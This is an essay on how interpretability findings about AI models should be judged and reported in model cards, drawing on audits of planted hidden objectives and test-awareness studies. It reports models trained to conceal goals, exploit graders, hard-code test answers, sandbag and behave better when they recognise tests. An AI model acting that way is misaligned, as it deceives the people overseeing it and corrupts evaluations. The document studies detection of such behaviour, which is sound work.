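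**Feature labels** save readers a lot of searching. If the developer also publishes the passages each label is based on, readers can correct labels that are too narrow, as Anthropic's "fraud/deception" label may have been. Outsiders can also write their own labels. *Explaining SAE features with foreign natural language* (2026) describes a method by Lin and Chanin, who fed an SAE feature's direction into a released verbaliser and got a fairly coherent description. The verbaliser was probably never trained on such directions, so it's unclear why this works, and its descriptions need the same test as any other label.

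**Training snapshots** let outsiders study when a model learned something. EleutherAI published 154 snapshots of each Pythia model, and the Allen Institute for AI publishes snapshots of its OLMo models along with the training data. If a researcher found when titles began to decide our film classifier's labels, they could look at the reviews it was trained on just before then. An 8-billion-parameter model takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so 154 snapshots would need about 2.5 terabytes, but even ten evenly spaced snapshots would narrow the search considerably.

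### Do the tools still work on a modified model?

Many people use a fine-tuned or compressed copy instead of the model that the developer examined. *SAEs usually transfer* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) tested whether SAEs trained on base models also work on the corresponding chat models. On the chat version of Mistral-7B, the base model's SAE raised the loss by 0.10, compared with 0.08 for an SAE trained on the chat model, but it explained less of the variance (61% against 69%). Transfer failed on Gemma 1 2B, where chat training had made unusually large changes to the weights.

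Lieberum and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma 2, with almost no extra loss but a weaker reconstruction. They suggest that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly a model uses its existing features, and adds some new ones for chat that have little effect on predicting the next word. If so, a base model's SAE could have an excellent loss figure and still miss the features that safety examiners are looking for, such as those linked to flattering users.

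Whether SAEs trained on a base model work on its chat version can also depend on the layer. *DLM-Scope* (2026) found that SAEs from the base version of Dream-7B worked on the chat version at five of the six layers tested, but not at the deepest. Dream-7B is a diffusion language model, which fills in words across a text instead of writing strictly from left to right.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tests Anthropic's released verbalisers on fine-tuned models, most of which had been lightly trained to keep a secret word. Reconstruction stayed about as good or improved for the Qwen and Gemma models. For Llama 3.3 70B, explained variance fell by 0.06 to 0.10 on neutral prompts and by 0.24 to 0.39 on prompts about the secret, so a check on neutral text would have missed most of the loss. The verbaliser for Qwen2.5-7B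 became unusable on Qwen2.5-Coder, a related model trained on a further 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly code.

Retraining the SAE on the modified model helps but may not restore the old features. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) followed a small Pythia model through repeated training on its own output. Adapting the SAE largely restored its reconstruction quality, but its few best features still detected particular concepts less well than before. A developer who updates an SAE therefore also has to recheck the feature labels.

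There is less evidence about probes. Chen and colleagues moved probes between models of different sizes and recovered most of the probes' performance, but they first had to learn a mapping between the two models' activations. Their result doesn't show that a probe works unchanged on a fine-tuned copy.

**Quantisation**, in its simplest form, uses the largest weight in a group to set the scale and rounds the others to the nearest step. With 8 bits per weight there are 127 steps between zero and the largest weight, but with 4 bits there are only 7. If the largest weight is 1, a weight of 0.10 becomes 0.102 with 8 bits and 0.143 with 4.

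*Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) used a Gemma Scope SAE to compare the original Gemma 2 2B with rounded copies. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A feature "survived" if its strength in the copy had a correlation above 0.9 with its strength in the original across half a million tokens, and was "damaged" if the correlation fell below 0.5.

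| Bits per weight | Features that survived | Features damaged | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.1% | 0% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 81.3% | 0% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 51.3% | 0% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 27.7% | 5.9% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 12.4% | 54.7% | +46.1% |

At 6 bits the model predicts text nearly as well as before, although about half of its features no longer closely match the original. Findings about the full-precision model are fairly safe to cite for an 8-bit copy, but a 4-bit copy needs its own check. The 4-bit figures probably exaggerate the problem for well-made copies, since Duan used only simple rounding and more careful methods reduce the error. Where the correlation is low, the model may still represent the concept, but in a slightly different direction that the old SAE detects poorly.

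*Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) is more reassuring, finding that 4-bit and 8-bit copies of a model have about as many inactive neurons as the original. But counting inactive neurons is a cruder measure, because a neuron can stay active while responding to different inputs than it did before quantization.

**Pruning** removes weights entirely. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports that an official SAE for Gemma 3 1B left 1.1% of the variance unexplained in the original model. When half the weights were removed, this rose to 2.4% with a careful method called Wanda and 7.7% with a method that removes the smallest weights. The original figure is remarkably low for an SAE with about 11 active features, so a few very large activations may be making all three results look better than they are. The SAE for Gemma 2 2B left 26.7% unexplained in the original model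 and 53.3% after the smallest half of the weights was removed.

### Closed models

Anthropic has released the code for its natural language autoencoders and versions for four open models, so outsiders can test the method. Blasi Núñez and colleagues applied the verbalisers to the difference between two models' activations, which Anthropic's experiments had not covered. The verbaliser named the secret word for most of the models trained to hide one. But it also often mentioned "book" whatever the secret was, so naming "book" for the model that was hiding that word is weak evidence that it detected the secret.

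They then used the method to identify what three badly behaved models had been trained on. The method scored 2.67 on average on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.80 for an AI agent that could only question the models. Two rival methods that read activations scored 3.18 and 3.55. These results help readers judge how far to trust verbalisers in general, but they don't show whether the 7.6% rate of test awareness that Anthropic reported for Claude Mythos Preview is accurate.

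An outside evaluator would need access to the model's activations to check that figure. The EU's code of practice provides for such access where appropriate. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, however, the published results from the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research were about what the model wrote, while Anthropic's staff studied its internals.

Outside evaluators could do useful work without the weights if the developer ran transcripts they chose and returned the activations from one layer. For a model with 4,096 numbers per token, the activations for 1,000 transcripts of 2,000 tokens each would take up about 16 gigabytes. The evaluators could then train their own probes and compare the tests with real conversations about equally serious subjects, which Anthropic's study did not do. Repeating a steering experiment would take more cooperation, because the developer would have to run the model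 with the evaluators' directions added, including controls the evaluators had chosen.

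## How far do reported findings explain what a model does?

Most published findings about a model's internals explain only a small part of its behaviour. They usually show that the model represents something, and sometimes that changing the representation changes the output. Few show how much of the model's ordinary behaviour depends on that representation. When researchers planted a behaviour in a model and asked auditors to find it, access to the internals sometimes helped, but well-designed prompting usually helped more.

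### From a finding to a claim about behaviour

Suppose the film developer reports that a direction in the classifier's activations tracks the title *Harbour Lights*. A reader might conclude that the classifier now on sale judges reviews by their titles. This conclusion depends on the five claims in the table, each of which can be false even if the ones above it are true.

| Claim | How it can fail | Evidence that addresses it |
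|---|---|---|
| The classifier represents the title | The direction tracks something else, such as praise | Hostile reviews of the same film; the usual controls for probes and SAEs |
| It uses the representation | Later layers ignore it | Changing the direction and running the classifier again, with an unrelated direction as a control |
| The representation accounts for much of the behaviour | The effect is real but small, or needs an unnaturally strong intervention | The share of ordinary outputs that change when the direction takes a normal value |
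| It does so on other data | The test reviews were unusual | The same experiment on reviews from another source |
| All this holds for the released version | The researchers studied an earlier snapshot or a different copy | The main check, repeated on the released weights |

The third claim is easy to overlook. Suppose the classifier mislabels 100 reviews that disagree with the general opinion of a film. If removing the title direction corrects 80 of them, the direction explains most of the errors. If it corrects only three, the developer can still truthfully report that the direction affects the labels, but 97 errors remain unexplained.

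Doubts about separate claims also add up. If a reader gives each claim a 90% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If nobody has checked whether the finding holds for the released version, and the reader gives that claim only a 50% chance, the combined chance falls to about 33%. Better evidence that raised one of the other claims from 90% to 99% would increase the combined chance only to about 36%, so the developer would do better to run the missing check.

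Even in a careful report, developers can miss the step of checking that a finding applies to the released model. Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview review a near-final draft of the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, and the feedback included a recommendation to confirm that a claim about late training applied to the released version.

### Information the model has and information it uses

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested whether interpretability tools can tell these apart. They fine-tuned 720 copies of Google's Gemma 2 2B to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule. In one scenario, each input described a car by ten properties, such as colour and horsepower, and the rule used between one and four of them. An AI investigator saw ten inputs with the model's answers, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict the model's answers to 90 more.

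The researchers trained some models to give the true reasons for their answers, some to give false reasons, and some to give none. The table shows how many of the investigator's predictions were correct.

| Extra information | Models with no explanations | Models with true explanations | Models with false explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
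| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |

Relevance patching is a refined form of gradient attribution. The logit lens converts a middle layer's activations into the words the model would predict if processing stopped there. Only the two gradient-based methods helped consistently. When the model gave true reasons, asking it for them worked better than any other method.

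To find out why, Zhong and colleagues analysed what made each tool's scores vary in the car scenario. With the logit lens, 47% of the variation depended on which property the score was for, and only 2% on whether the rule used that property. With relevance patching, the figures were 3% and 56%. The logit lens mostly showed, for example, that the input mentioned a colour, which the investigator already knew.

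They also proved a limit on how much a tool can help:

largest possible gain in accuracy ≤ √(I ÷ 2)

Here I is the information, measured in nats, that the tool adds about the model's answer beyond the examples and the model's own explanation. If I is 0.005, the gain can't exceed √0.0025, or 5 percentage points. If the examples and explanation already reveal the rule, I is zero and no internal tool can improve the predictions. A developer who credits a discovery to interpretability should therefore check whether asking the model a few questions would have revealed the same thing.

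The test models were small and their rules artificial, and some of the tools may have done badly because the training had damaged the models. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) retrained 80 of the models on the same rules by a gentler method. The original versions scored only 86% as well as the unmodified Gemma model on a test of chat quality. The logit lens tended to improve most where retraining restored the most general ability. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason not to dismiss the logit lens based on *Pando* alone.

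### Searching for a planted behaviour

Marks and colleagues (2025) ran an influential experiment on a harder problem, in which the auditors did not know what kind of behaviour to look for. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found the objective.

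*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) compares teams that had interpretability tools with a team that had no access to the training data. The result shows that a well-equipped team can uncover a concealed objective, but not how much of the success came from examining the model's internals. The teams differed in more than one way, and a team that can search the training data may find an objective without looking at any activations.

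Sheshadri and colleagues, some of them at Anthropic, built a larger test that compares tools. They gave each copy of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, then trained the model not to confess, using a weaker or a stronger method. These combinations produced 56 models. An investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 could chat with a model and use one additional tool. It made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

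Without an additional tool, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools all used a second AI model to write many varied prompts. With the most successful of these, the investigator succeeded in 58.0% of runs. That tool had the model under test continue plain text outside the usual chat format.

The five tools that used model internals raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that were trained from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They did worst on models with the stronger training, where they lowered average success by almost 4 percentage points. These models were the best at keeping secrets, so an auditor would most want the tools to work on them.

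An SAE clearly helped in one case. A model trained on documents was sceptical of AI regulation, and the basic investigator noticed this in 1 of 16 runs. With an SAE, the investigator noticed it in 8 runs, because features related to AI governance led it to ask about the subject. But it succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two prompting tools.

These figures depend on the investigator as well as the tool. Another model had learned to cheat on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The SAE gave a good clue, a feature for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the investigator asked general coding questions and missed the behaviour. Experienced researchers with several weeks and the training data might have followed it up. *AuditBench* is therefore better evidence about automated audits than about what a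 developer's own team can find.

Prompting also worked better in other experiments. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a secret while denying that they knew it. The most effective way to uncover the secret was to write the beginning of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. SAEs and the logit lens helped less, though activation oracles have since done better on similar tasks. Some of these prompting methods, such as having the model complete the user's message, need more access than a standard service offers.

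Auditors can also raise false alarms. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team had to decide which of five models were hiding their abilities and which were harmless decoys. It classified only one correctly, then two once it could also train the models.

### Are planted behaviours a fair test?

The way researchers plant a behaviour strongly affects how easy it is to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) gave 61 small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

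Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average, but only 10.8% of the time when it had been added to the data for an original stage of the model's training. Of the seven methods, this one is closer to how an unwanted habit would arise in practice. The gap is unlikely to be random, because changing the order of the training data made little difference in a smaller check. Success rates from models with narrow extra training may therefore be too optimistic for released models, although these models had only about a billion parameters and none of the quirks was dangerous.

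The best results also tended to come from comparing a model with an earlier version of itself. Szablewski and colleagues point out that many of the most capable models have no natural version to compare with. A developer has its own training snapshots, but an outside auditor usually has no earlier version to use.

Wang and colleagues planted a more realistic fault, bias in medical decisions. They audited 163 versions of Llama 3.1 8B, each with one of three biases, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients. All three internal tools they tried helped the auditor find the race bias, which was the easiest to find. For age bias, which was the hardest to find, steering lowered the auditor's average score by 0.21 on a five-point scale.

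The more often a model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning, the more likely an auditor was to find it by prompting alone (a correlation of 0.79). Internal tools would be most valuable for biases that a model never mentions, but the age results suggest that the tools are unreliable for those biases.

### When a search finds nothing

Suppose a harmful behaviour occurs in 1 of every 10,000 transcripts, and a developer searches 1,000 random transcripts with a detector that never makes a mistake. The chance that the search contains even one example is

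1 − (1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

If a behaviour occurs about 100 times in every million conversations with customers, the developer would need about 30,000 transcripts for a 95% chance of finding at least one case, or 60,000 if the detector catches only half of the cases. Scenarios designed to provoke the behaviour can make it more common and easier to find, but not if the model identifies them as tests.

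"No deception feature found" is even weaker evidence. A developer searching transcripts can at least estimate how many examples the search missed, but a feature dictionary may not contain the relevant direction at all. Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs can miss most of the true directions. The feature may also have a label that nobody connects with deception, or be active only in transcripts too rare to appear in the sample. And a model could mislead someone by leaving out a fact, without having any single feature that represents deception.

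Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has some deceptive tendency, and that a feature search would reveal it 10% of the time if it existed. After a search that finds nothing, the chance is

(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 18%

The search has barely changed the reader's estimate. If it would reveal such a tendency 70% of the time, the estimate would fall to 7%, which is a useful result. A developer can measure this success rate by planting behaviours in copies of the model and running the same search on them. The developer should use several training methods to plant the behaviours, because the measured rate depends heavily on the method.

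Seth and Sankarapu, who work at the AI company Lexsi Labs, argue that behavioural tests can't verify the absence of a hidden objective, because a model that conceals one during testing produces the same test results as a model that has none. They call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party can't check it under comparable conditions, or if the evidence doesn't support the conclusion. Anthropic's findings about Claude's internals are fragile in the first sense, because outsiders don't have the activations. Seth and Sankarapu say that fragile claims can still be true, and they don't think interpretability is mature enough to settle whether a model has a hidden objective either.

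Tests cannot prove that a model has no hidden objective. They can make one less likely, because concealing an objective across many varied situations is harder than having none. But the size of that effect is unknown, so a model card that reports no sign of a hidden objective should not claim that the model has none.

### How true findings can mislead

A report can contain only accurate results and still give the wrong impression. In one figure, Cywiński and colleagues show tools that examine a model's internals detecting the user's gender while the model denies knowing it. The caption says the examples are "cherry-picked for clarity", and an appendix has more examples. Without the caption's warning, readers would probably take the figure as typical.

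Case studies in a system card raise the same problem. Suppose a developer investigates 40 strange transcripts, finds convincing explanations for four, and publishes only those. Each explanation may be right, but readers will think the methods can usually explain strange behaviour, even though they failed on the other 36.

Labels can also imply more than the data support. One tool in *AuditBench* steers a model along an "honesty" direction, which researchers derived by contrasting honest and dishonest responses. The steered models often gave false confessions of misbehaviour. Investigators followed these false leads, and their success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%. The direction is related to honesty in the examples used to derive it, but adding it did not make the models tell the truth.

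The card for Claude Opus 4.8 shows how a broad label can distort a comparison. In about 0.1% of training episodes, the model speculated in its written reasoning about satisfying a grader in ways that departed from the purpose of the task. The activation verbaliser found unstated reasoning about a grader in about 5% of episodes. This is fifty times as high, partly because it includes harmless thoughts about grading. A closer comparison is with the 0.5% of episodes in which the verbaliser's descriptions suggested an attempt to exploit the grader. That is only five times the rate in the written reasoning, and it includes some cases that Anthropic considers benign. The written reasoning probably misses some exploitation, but these figures can't show how much.

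*Claude Opus 4.8*, by thezvi, quotes the overall verdict that the risk of Opus 4.8 acting against its developer's intentions is "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview". How far the white-box results support this verdict depends on how we interpret the steering experiment, in which the model became less honest when Anthropic inhibited its awareness of being tested. If the change in awareness caused the drop in honesty, the model may be less honest in ordinary use than in tests, and its honesty scores deserve less trust. If the steering simply damaged the model, we can't learn from the experiment whether the scores depend on awareness. We would then lose a source of reassurance but have no new reason to distrust the scores.

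**Using judges from the same model family** is a further weakness. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.7 to summarise training transcripts of its successor, Opus 4.8, and to score how well Opus 4.8 followed the company's written principles. The automated audits, about 2,600 sessions, relied on Mythos Preview and a version of Opus 4.7. Two judges that each miss 10% of problems will both miss only 1% if their errors are independent, but the full 10% if they miss the same problems, in which case their agreement adds no evidence.

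Anthropic acknowledges that a Claude judge may pass on its biases, and it tested whether the judge gave higher scores when told that the work was Claude's. This is a reasonable test for favouritism, but it can't detect mistakes that the judge shares with the model it grades, because the judge would mark those correct even without knowing whose work it was. The UK AI Security Institute and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, also evaluated Opus 4.8. Their work makes the assessment more independent, though it covered fewer scenarios. Having people, or another company's model, regrade a random sample would test for shared mistakes more directly.

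### What partial evidence can do

Showing that a test is misleading takes much less evidence than explaining a model. If swapping titles changes most of the film classifier's labels, the developer knows its test score won't carry over to new films, even without knowing how the classifier handles sarcasm or praise. The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was similarly useful because it gave good reason to doubt a perfect score on one set of scenarios.

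Internal evidence is also valuable when a model's own account is wrong. In *Pando*, false explanations made the investigator slightly worse at predicting the model's answers than no explanation at all, while relevance patching improved its predictions by almost 4 percentage points. The gain was about 10 percentage points when the investigator saw only three examples instead of ten, and it shrank as examples were added. Relevance patching is therefore most useful when an auditor can ask the model only a few questions.

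One objection is that less laborious methods can often expose the same problem, as Anthropic's filter for unrealistic messages did for Sonnet 4.5. But steering can damage a model, while a filter can change the difficulty of a scenario as well as its realism. Because the two experiments have different weaknesses and both suggested that awareness had improved the scores, that conclusion is more credible than it would be from either alone.

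Seth and Sankarapu's proposal fits these results because it gives internal evidence a limited role. They would use probes, activation patching and comparisons of a model before and after training to supplement behavioural tests in the voluntary testing that outside groups already do before some releases. The groups would need access to activations, which they do not routinely have.

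## Which findings are worth publishing, and in what form?

A finding is worth publishing in a model card or system card if it could change a reader's decision, adds to what the behavioural tests show, and has held up in an experiment with a control. It should also concern the released version. If it doesn't, the card should name the version that researchers studied. By these criteria, a card should include a well-tested warning that the model relies on a misleading cue, but not a collection of interesting features. An entry of nine short fields is enough for most findings.

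### Five criteria

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) calls interpretability work actionable if it informs decisions that people would not otherwise have made, with goals outside interpretability research. A developer can apply this standard to a model card by naming a reader and a decision that the finding would inform. For example, a cinema chain that knows our film classifier relies mostly on titles can decide not to use it on new releases. Even researchers who aim to be useful often miss this standard. Reviewers at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability flagged 21.8% of the submitted papers as insufficiently actionable.

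This standard may exclude results from curiosity-driven research. David Bau, whom Orgad and colleagues cite, defends such research because nobody yet knows which techniques will turn out to be useful. That is a good reason to do the research and publish it in papers, but a weaker reason to put the results in a card instead of linking to the paper, because most people who open a card are deciding whether and how to use one model.

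The finding should also tell readers something they couldn't learn from behavioural tests. Orgad and colleagues object to "grading on a curve", where researchers compare interpretability methods only with each other. They want comparisons with alternatives such as prompting and fine-tuning, which often did better at steering language models on the AxBench benchmark. If a few well-chosen prompts would reveal the same problem, the developer should report those prompts under Evaluation, where more readers can check them.

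Internal evidence that only confirms a test score can still be useful if there is reason to doubt the score. Apollo Research had reason to doubt Claude Sonnet 4.5's low deception rates, and more tests of the same kind could not have resolved that doubt.

The testing required depends on the claim. Showing that a direction affects the output requires an intervention, while showing that a probe detects something requires only held-out data, meaning examples not used to build the probe.

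An intervention can still mislead. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, describe how Makelov and colleagues patched what appeared to be the right direction for a known feature and saw the expected change in behaviour. Activating a different direction, at right angles to the first, produced the same change, so the experiment didn't single out the direction the researchers had in mind.

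A control is therefore necessary. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) recommend checks against random models and scrambled labels, like those used for heat maps. Orgad and colleagues add that an intervention should leave unrelated behaviour alone. For example, removing the title direction from the film classifier should barely affect its labels for reviews that name no film.

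The last criterion, naming the version, matters because readers confuse versions. Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Model Cards*, gave 20 business and data analysts without formal machine learning training the card for a sentiment classifier fine-tuned from a general language model. Some of the information was on the base model's card. Two of the analysts thought that both models classified sentiment, and one thought that the training dataset was the model. Readers like these can't be expected to work out that a finding came from an earlier snapshot.

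### Applying the criteria

Reliance on a misleading cue is the strongest candidate for publication. Orgad and colleagues cite research that used activation patching to test whether models rely too heavily on patients' demographic information when making clinical predictions. A hospital that read such a finding could test the model on its own patients before using it. The developer should report how often the cue changes the output across a dataset.

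The card should repeat the warning under "Bias, Risks and Limitations". Participants in Hugging Face's small user study ranked that section second among those they would look at first, so a warning there is likely to reach more people than one under Model Examination.

**A gallery of interesting features** meets few of the criteria. If a developer shows 20 of an SAE's roughly 65,000 features, each with a label and some striking passages, readers can't tell whether those features affect the model's behaviour or how many of the rest make no sense. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, says that researchers often report carefully selected examples and may leave out failures and coverage statistics.

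The gallery of features would also depend on which SAE was used. According to Lin and Liu, Leask and colleagues found that about a third of the features in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. Releasing the SAE and its labels for researchers to explore would be better than publishing a gallery. A single feature can go in the model card once someone has shown that changing it changes something readers care about.

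**A probe for a safety-relevant state** is worth reporting if readers can use the results. Suppose a probe detects when a model represents a request as harmful, and it catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If 100 of every 100,000 requests are harmful, the probe will catch 90 of them and raise 999 false alarms, so only about one alarm in twelve will be real. An application developer could use these figures to decide whether to block flagged requests or send them to a person. Reporting only that the probe is 99% accurate would be true, but it would barely help with that decision.

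Besides running the usual controls for probes, the developer should compare this one with a classifier that reads only the text.

A null result such as "we found no deception feature" should come with the success rate of the search. For example, if the same search found a planted behaviour in 14 of 20 altered copies of the model, the model card could report a 70% success rate on planted behaviours, with a 95% interval from 48% to 85%.

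Publishing null results also corrects the impression left by reporting only successful searches. Lan and colleagues propose an online platform where researchers could post negative results, replications and partial results that don't fit into a paper. A card can take the simpler step of distinguishing "examined, nothing found" from "not examined". In another part of Crisan and colleagues' study, two of the ten experts similarly wanted cards to state explicitly whether anyone had assessed bias.

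### What different readers need

Application developers mostly need to know when a model will fail and what to do about it, but model cards often leave this out. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites research showing that documentation covers model details, training data and intended use much more than limitations and evaluation procedures.

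The first line of an examination section should state the finding's practical consequence in ordinary words. In a study by Crisan and colleagues, almost half of the 20 analysts could not correctly explain what a sentiment classifier did after reading its standard model card. One said they would lose patience after 30 to 40 seconds of searching. Most of these readers would not follow a section that opens with "ablating direction 812 in layer 14".

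An auditor needs enough detail to challenge the claim, including the exact version, the controls and, where possible, the means to repeat the experiment. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published benchmark results in *Evaluation Cards*. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Of the 181 groups of results that came from several organisations, 52% had scores that differed by more than the team's 5% threshold. Interpretability findings involve more choices than most benchmarks do, so they are unlikely to be more consistent.

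Researchers want all of this plus code and data, most of which can go in a linked document. Some practitioners also prefer detail. In a pilot study for *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (2025), 15 of 23 responses favoured the more detailed levels of a structured card. The 95% interval is 45% to 81%, so this preference might not be a majority view.

For the general public, a sentence or two is usually enough. Anthropic (2026) publishes short summaries of its models' capabilities, safety tests and safeguards on its Transparency Hub, with links to the full system cards. Reuel and colleagues built two views of the same record. The research view lists missing settings by name, while the default summary might read, "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." The film classifier's summary could be "This tool often judges a review by the film's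 title."

**Interactive cards** let readers try the model. In Crisan and colleagues' study, 18 of the 20 analysts found the interactive card easier to read and understand than the standard one. But the team had also improved the layout and wording, and many of the features that helped were not interactive. In Hugging Face's study, most of the eight participants felt overwhelmed by an interactive card made by Nazneen Rajani, one of Crisan's co-authors. For the film classifier, a box where readers can swap the film title in their own review would be a good extra, but the card should make sense without it.

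### A compact entry

Several existing schemes provide parts of a suitable format. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short report that links each score to its benchmark, metric and prompting method. The report also has room for outside risk assessments, and the paper calls for developers to provide a clear way to challenge published claims. When the researchers filled in the form for three models, they found no specific safety results for Qwen3-4B-Base or Gemini Flash 2.0, and only one average across six datasets for OLMo 2. A fixed form makes such gaps easy to see, though the researchers say the format's usefulness still needs testing.

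Reuel and colleagues' Evaluation Cards fill in much of the record automatically from existing sources and flag what is missing. Both schemes are for evaluation scores, so neither covers other possible explanations for a finding about a model's internals.

Lin and Liu usefully propose that researchers say whether a claim is causal, name the method and assumptions that support it, test at least one assumption, and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed. They examined ten papers by hand and had two people code 30 from their titles, abstracts and publication details. None had a dedicated section on assumptions. The coders agreed on how fully a paper disclosed its assumptions for only 57% of the 30, partly because they disagreed about whether informal remarks on limitations counted. A separate field for alternative explanations would leave less room for such disagreement.

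Lan and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong without one. Two peer-reviewed studies reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a network. A third study later showed that both were partly right, but that their results couldn't be compared directly because their methods differed.

The entry below combines these schemes with the five criteria. The Sonnet 4.5 column uses results from Anthropic's audit, with intervals calculated from its counts.

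| Field | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Film classifier (all numbers invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Suppressing representations of being tested made the model misbehave in some artificial scenarios, so its scores on them may be too favourable | The label often follows the film's title, so test the classifier before using it on new films |
| Version examined | The final model | Version 1.2, the one offered for download |
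| Method | Inhibited 14 directions, one at a time | Replaced each title with that of a film with the opposite reputation |
| Data | 100 AI-written scenarios, similar to some used in training | 400 reviews from a website not used in training |
| Effect, with 95% interval | Misaligned actions rose from 0% (0–3.7%) to 9% (4.8–16.2%) with the most effective direction; most of the others gave 0–5% | Label changed in 248 of 400 reviews, or 62% (57–67%) |
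| Control | Ten random SAE features: no misaligned actions | Titles with the same reputation: label changed in 12 of 400, or 3% (2–5%) |
| Known alternatives | Steering may have impaired the model's judgement; some directions may also help it recognise fraud | The new title may clash with other details, such as actors' names |
| What it does not show | How often the model misbehaves in real use; that the steered model is safer than Claude Sonnet 4 | Whether actors' names have a similar effect; whether compressed copies behave the same way |
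| Materials released | A written account; no weights or activations | Weights, all 1,200 versions of the reviews, and the script |

The field for what a finding does not show should address readers' most likely mistake. Transformer reported that, even with its awareness suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 was at least as aligned as previous Claude models, but 100 honeypots were too few to establish that it was at least as aligned as Claude Sonnet 4. A journalist could easily miss this limitation in a 26-page section, but would be more likely to notice it in a table.

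The film entry would still be a substantial addition to most cards. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that 67% of models on Hugging Face had a card, with a median length of about 238 words. The entry would make a card of that length about 50% longer. A developer who wants a shorter card could include only the claim and what it does not show, and link to the rest.

### Objections to publishing

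**Effort.** One of Crisan and colleagues' experts said that model cards are uninformative because they are difficult to make. Reuel and colleagues add that new forms duplicate work already done for other documents, and that developers have rarely adopted them. Dhar and colleagues conclude that reports should be easy to write and should not require evaluations that use too much computing.

This is a strong argument against making an examination section compulsory for everyone. It is weaker against an optional entry, particularly if developers can leave fields blank, as Reuel and colleagues allow. The film experiment needs only 1,200 runs of a small classifier, so designing the title swaps would take longer than running them. A small developer who fine-tunes a large language model can't be expected to study its internals and should write "not examined".

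A developer can fill in all nine fields and still have run a poor experiment. Lan and colleagues warn that a study that passes a checklist can give a "false sense of rigor". Two analysts in Crisan and colleagues' study similarly worried that too much guidance on ethics and safety could falsely reassure readers.

Awarding no badge or score for a complete entry would help. Reuel and colleagues take a similar approach, showing readers which information is missing without grading developers. Analysts in Crisan and colleagues' study said that warnings and prompts helped them interpret a card, but the study didn't measure whether these made their judgements more accurate, so this objection remains partly unanswered.

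**Misuse.** A direction that helps a model recognise or refuse harmful requests could also help someone weaken those refusals. Orgad and colleagues cite a broader concern from Segerie and others that interpretability research which improves performance is "dual use". Publishing a refusal direction is risky mainly for downloadable models, since customers of an ordinary online service can't change the model's activations.

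People who have the weights can often find such directions themselves with published methods, so releasing one may save them effort without giving them a new ability. Even so, few readers need the direction itself. The developer can publish the claim, the effect size and the control, and share the direction only with vetted researchers. The disadvantage is that the public can't repeat the experiment.

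**Trade secrets.** Detailed documentation can help competitors, as Mamirov and colleagues warn, particularly when the training data explains a behaviour. But most entries would disclose little of commercial value, and Anthropic published its long account of Sonnet 4.5's internals without releasing the weights. When the weights are withheld, the developer's account is also more important, because outsiders can't study the internals themselves.

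Many machine learning practitioners would rather put the effort into behavioural testing or other established methods. Orgad and colleagues say that people who mainly want to build better models need decisive evidence that interpretability beats the alternatives with little extra effort, and they admit that many lines of research lack this evidence. In the experiments with planted behaviours, good prompting usually found more than internal tools did, which supports the sceptics.

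For a developer with only a week, behavioural tests are usually the better choice. Swapping titles is a good compromise, since it needs no access to the network's internals and still shows what the classifier relies on. Examining a model's internals is most justified when the tests themselves are suspect, as with the suite whose full results Anthropic withheld for Claude Haiku 4.5. Running more variations on that suite's three core scenarios would not have made it more trustworthy.

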